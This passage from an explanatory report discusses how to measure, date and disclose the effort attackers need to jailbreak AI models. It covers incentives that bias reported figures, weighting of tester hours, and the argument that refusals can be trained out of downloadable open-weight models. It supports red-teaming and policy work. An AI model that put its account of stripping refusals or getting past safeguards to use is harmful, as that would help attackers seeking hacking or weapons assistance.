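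Most of the nine items would be safe to publish on these terms. The team could give its time as "100 to 200 hours" and report the hours lost to failed approaches without naming the approaches. Some risk would remain, because people who hear that somebody broke a model in two hours may decide that a search is worth their time. Waiting for a fix before publishing reduces that risk for a hosted model but not for one that people have already downloaded. For a downloadable model, it may be best to give the full report only to governments and trusted researchers.

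Effort figures also go out of date quickly, for instance when somebody posts a jailbreak or computing gets cheaper. Testers can date each figure, name the model version, and list money and time separately so that readers can update them. In the invented study, a reader could lower the $720 in fees as prices fall and leave the 160 hours unchanged.

Even a current figure for attacker effort can't account for what attackers will learn later. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore suggests that developers leave a margin of safety when deciding whether to release a model, with a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain.

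### Who gains from a high or a low figure

Developers usually gain from reporting that an attack took a lot of effort. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to play down a successful jailbreak. Companies may also be afraid to keep records, because legal scholars have warned that documenting a risk could help plaintiffs prove negligence.

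Red teams and journalists usually gain from low figures, because "$58" and "ten minutes" attract more attention than a table of hours. These incentives can reverse. A developer that sells a hacking model to defenders benefits from showing how little human help it needs, and a contestant may exaggerate the hours behind a prize-winning jailbreak to seem dedicated. Cunningham and colleagues relied on people's own reports of how long they took to find their jailbreaks.

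Outside evaluators depend on developers for access. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for OpenAI and other companies before release. FAR.AI says developers listen to its findings but dispute how severe they are and decide alone when to update their safeguards. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing figure might reasonably worry about losing access.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) points out that outside evaluators often get more restricted access than a company's own red team. It proposes weighting each hour of testing by the tester's independence and access. With illustrative weights of 1 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for ordinary customer access, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers with customer access would count as 200.

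That may be a sensible way to judge how thoroughly people have searched for weaknesses, but it would measure attacker effort poorly. Most people who attack a hosted model have only customer access, so those 1,000 hours are the closest to a real attack. Publishing the raw hours and the level of access separately would serve both purposes.

Testers can reduce the influence of these incentives by choosing their headline figure before the test starts and keeping logs for an independent reviewer.

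### Which figures matter if guardrails can't stop experts

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security specialist Eric Rescorla (2026) argues that model guardrails cannot stop sophisticated users. He considers them modestly effective on hosted models, but a sophisticated user can download an open-weight model, leave out the filters and train away the refusals with little loss of ability. Uncensored copies are already widely available. At best, he writes, guardrails force well-funded attackers to supply their own computing power and accept slightly worse results.

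Tests by Scale AI support part of this argument. In September 2026, the company gave six models 1,849 prompts asking for help with hacking. Oathout and colleagues report that the leading open-weight model gave harmful and usable answers to 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model did so for less than 16%, and two of them for less than 1%. An attacker with the open-weight model's parameters could probably raise its rate above 44% by removing the remaining refusals.

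If Rescorla is right, the cost of using an open-weight model limits what a sophisticated attacker would pay for a jailbreak. Suppose a group could do a job with an open-weight model for $2,000 in rented computing and 50 extra hours of expert work, at $100 an hour, to make up for the weaker model. The group would not pay more than that $7,000 total to jailbreak a hosted model, so it makes no difference whether a jailbreak costs $10,000 or $50,000.

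For such attackers, the most useful figures are how much computing and extra labour an open-weight model requires, and how much work remains after any model has answered. Rescorla wants defenders to concentrate on that remaining work, for instance by restricting the materials for chemical and biological weapons and by making critical software more secure. To judge those defences, analysts need to know how long it takes to obtain restricted materials or break into a defended network, but red teams rarely collect such figures.

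The hours needed to find a jailbreak are still worth recording where open-weight models can't do the job. An open-weight model that is slightly worse overall may fail completely at a task that only the newest models can complete. The hours also matter for attackers who lack the money or skill to run a large model themselves. But many of them would copy a jailbreak instead of searching for one, and for them the effort of reusing it matters more than the hours someone else spent finding it.
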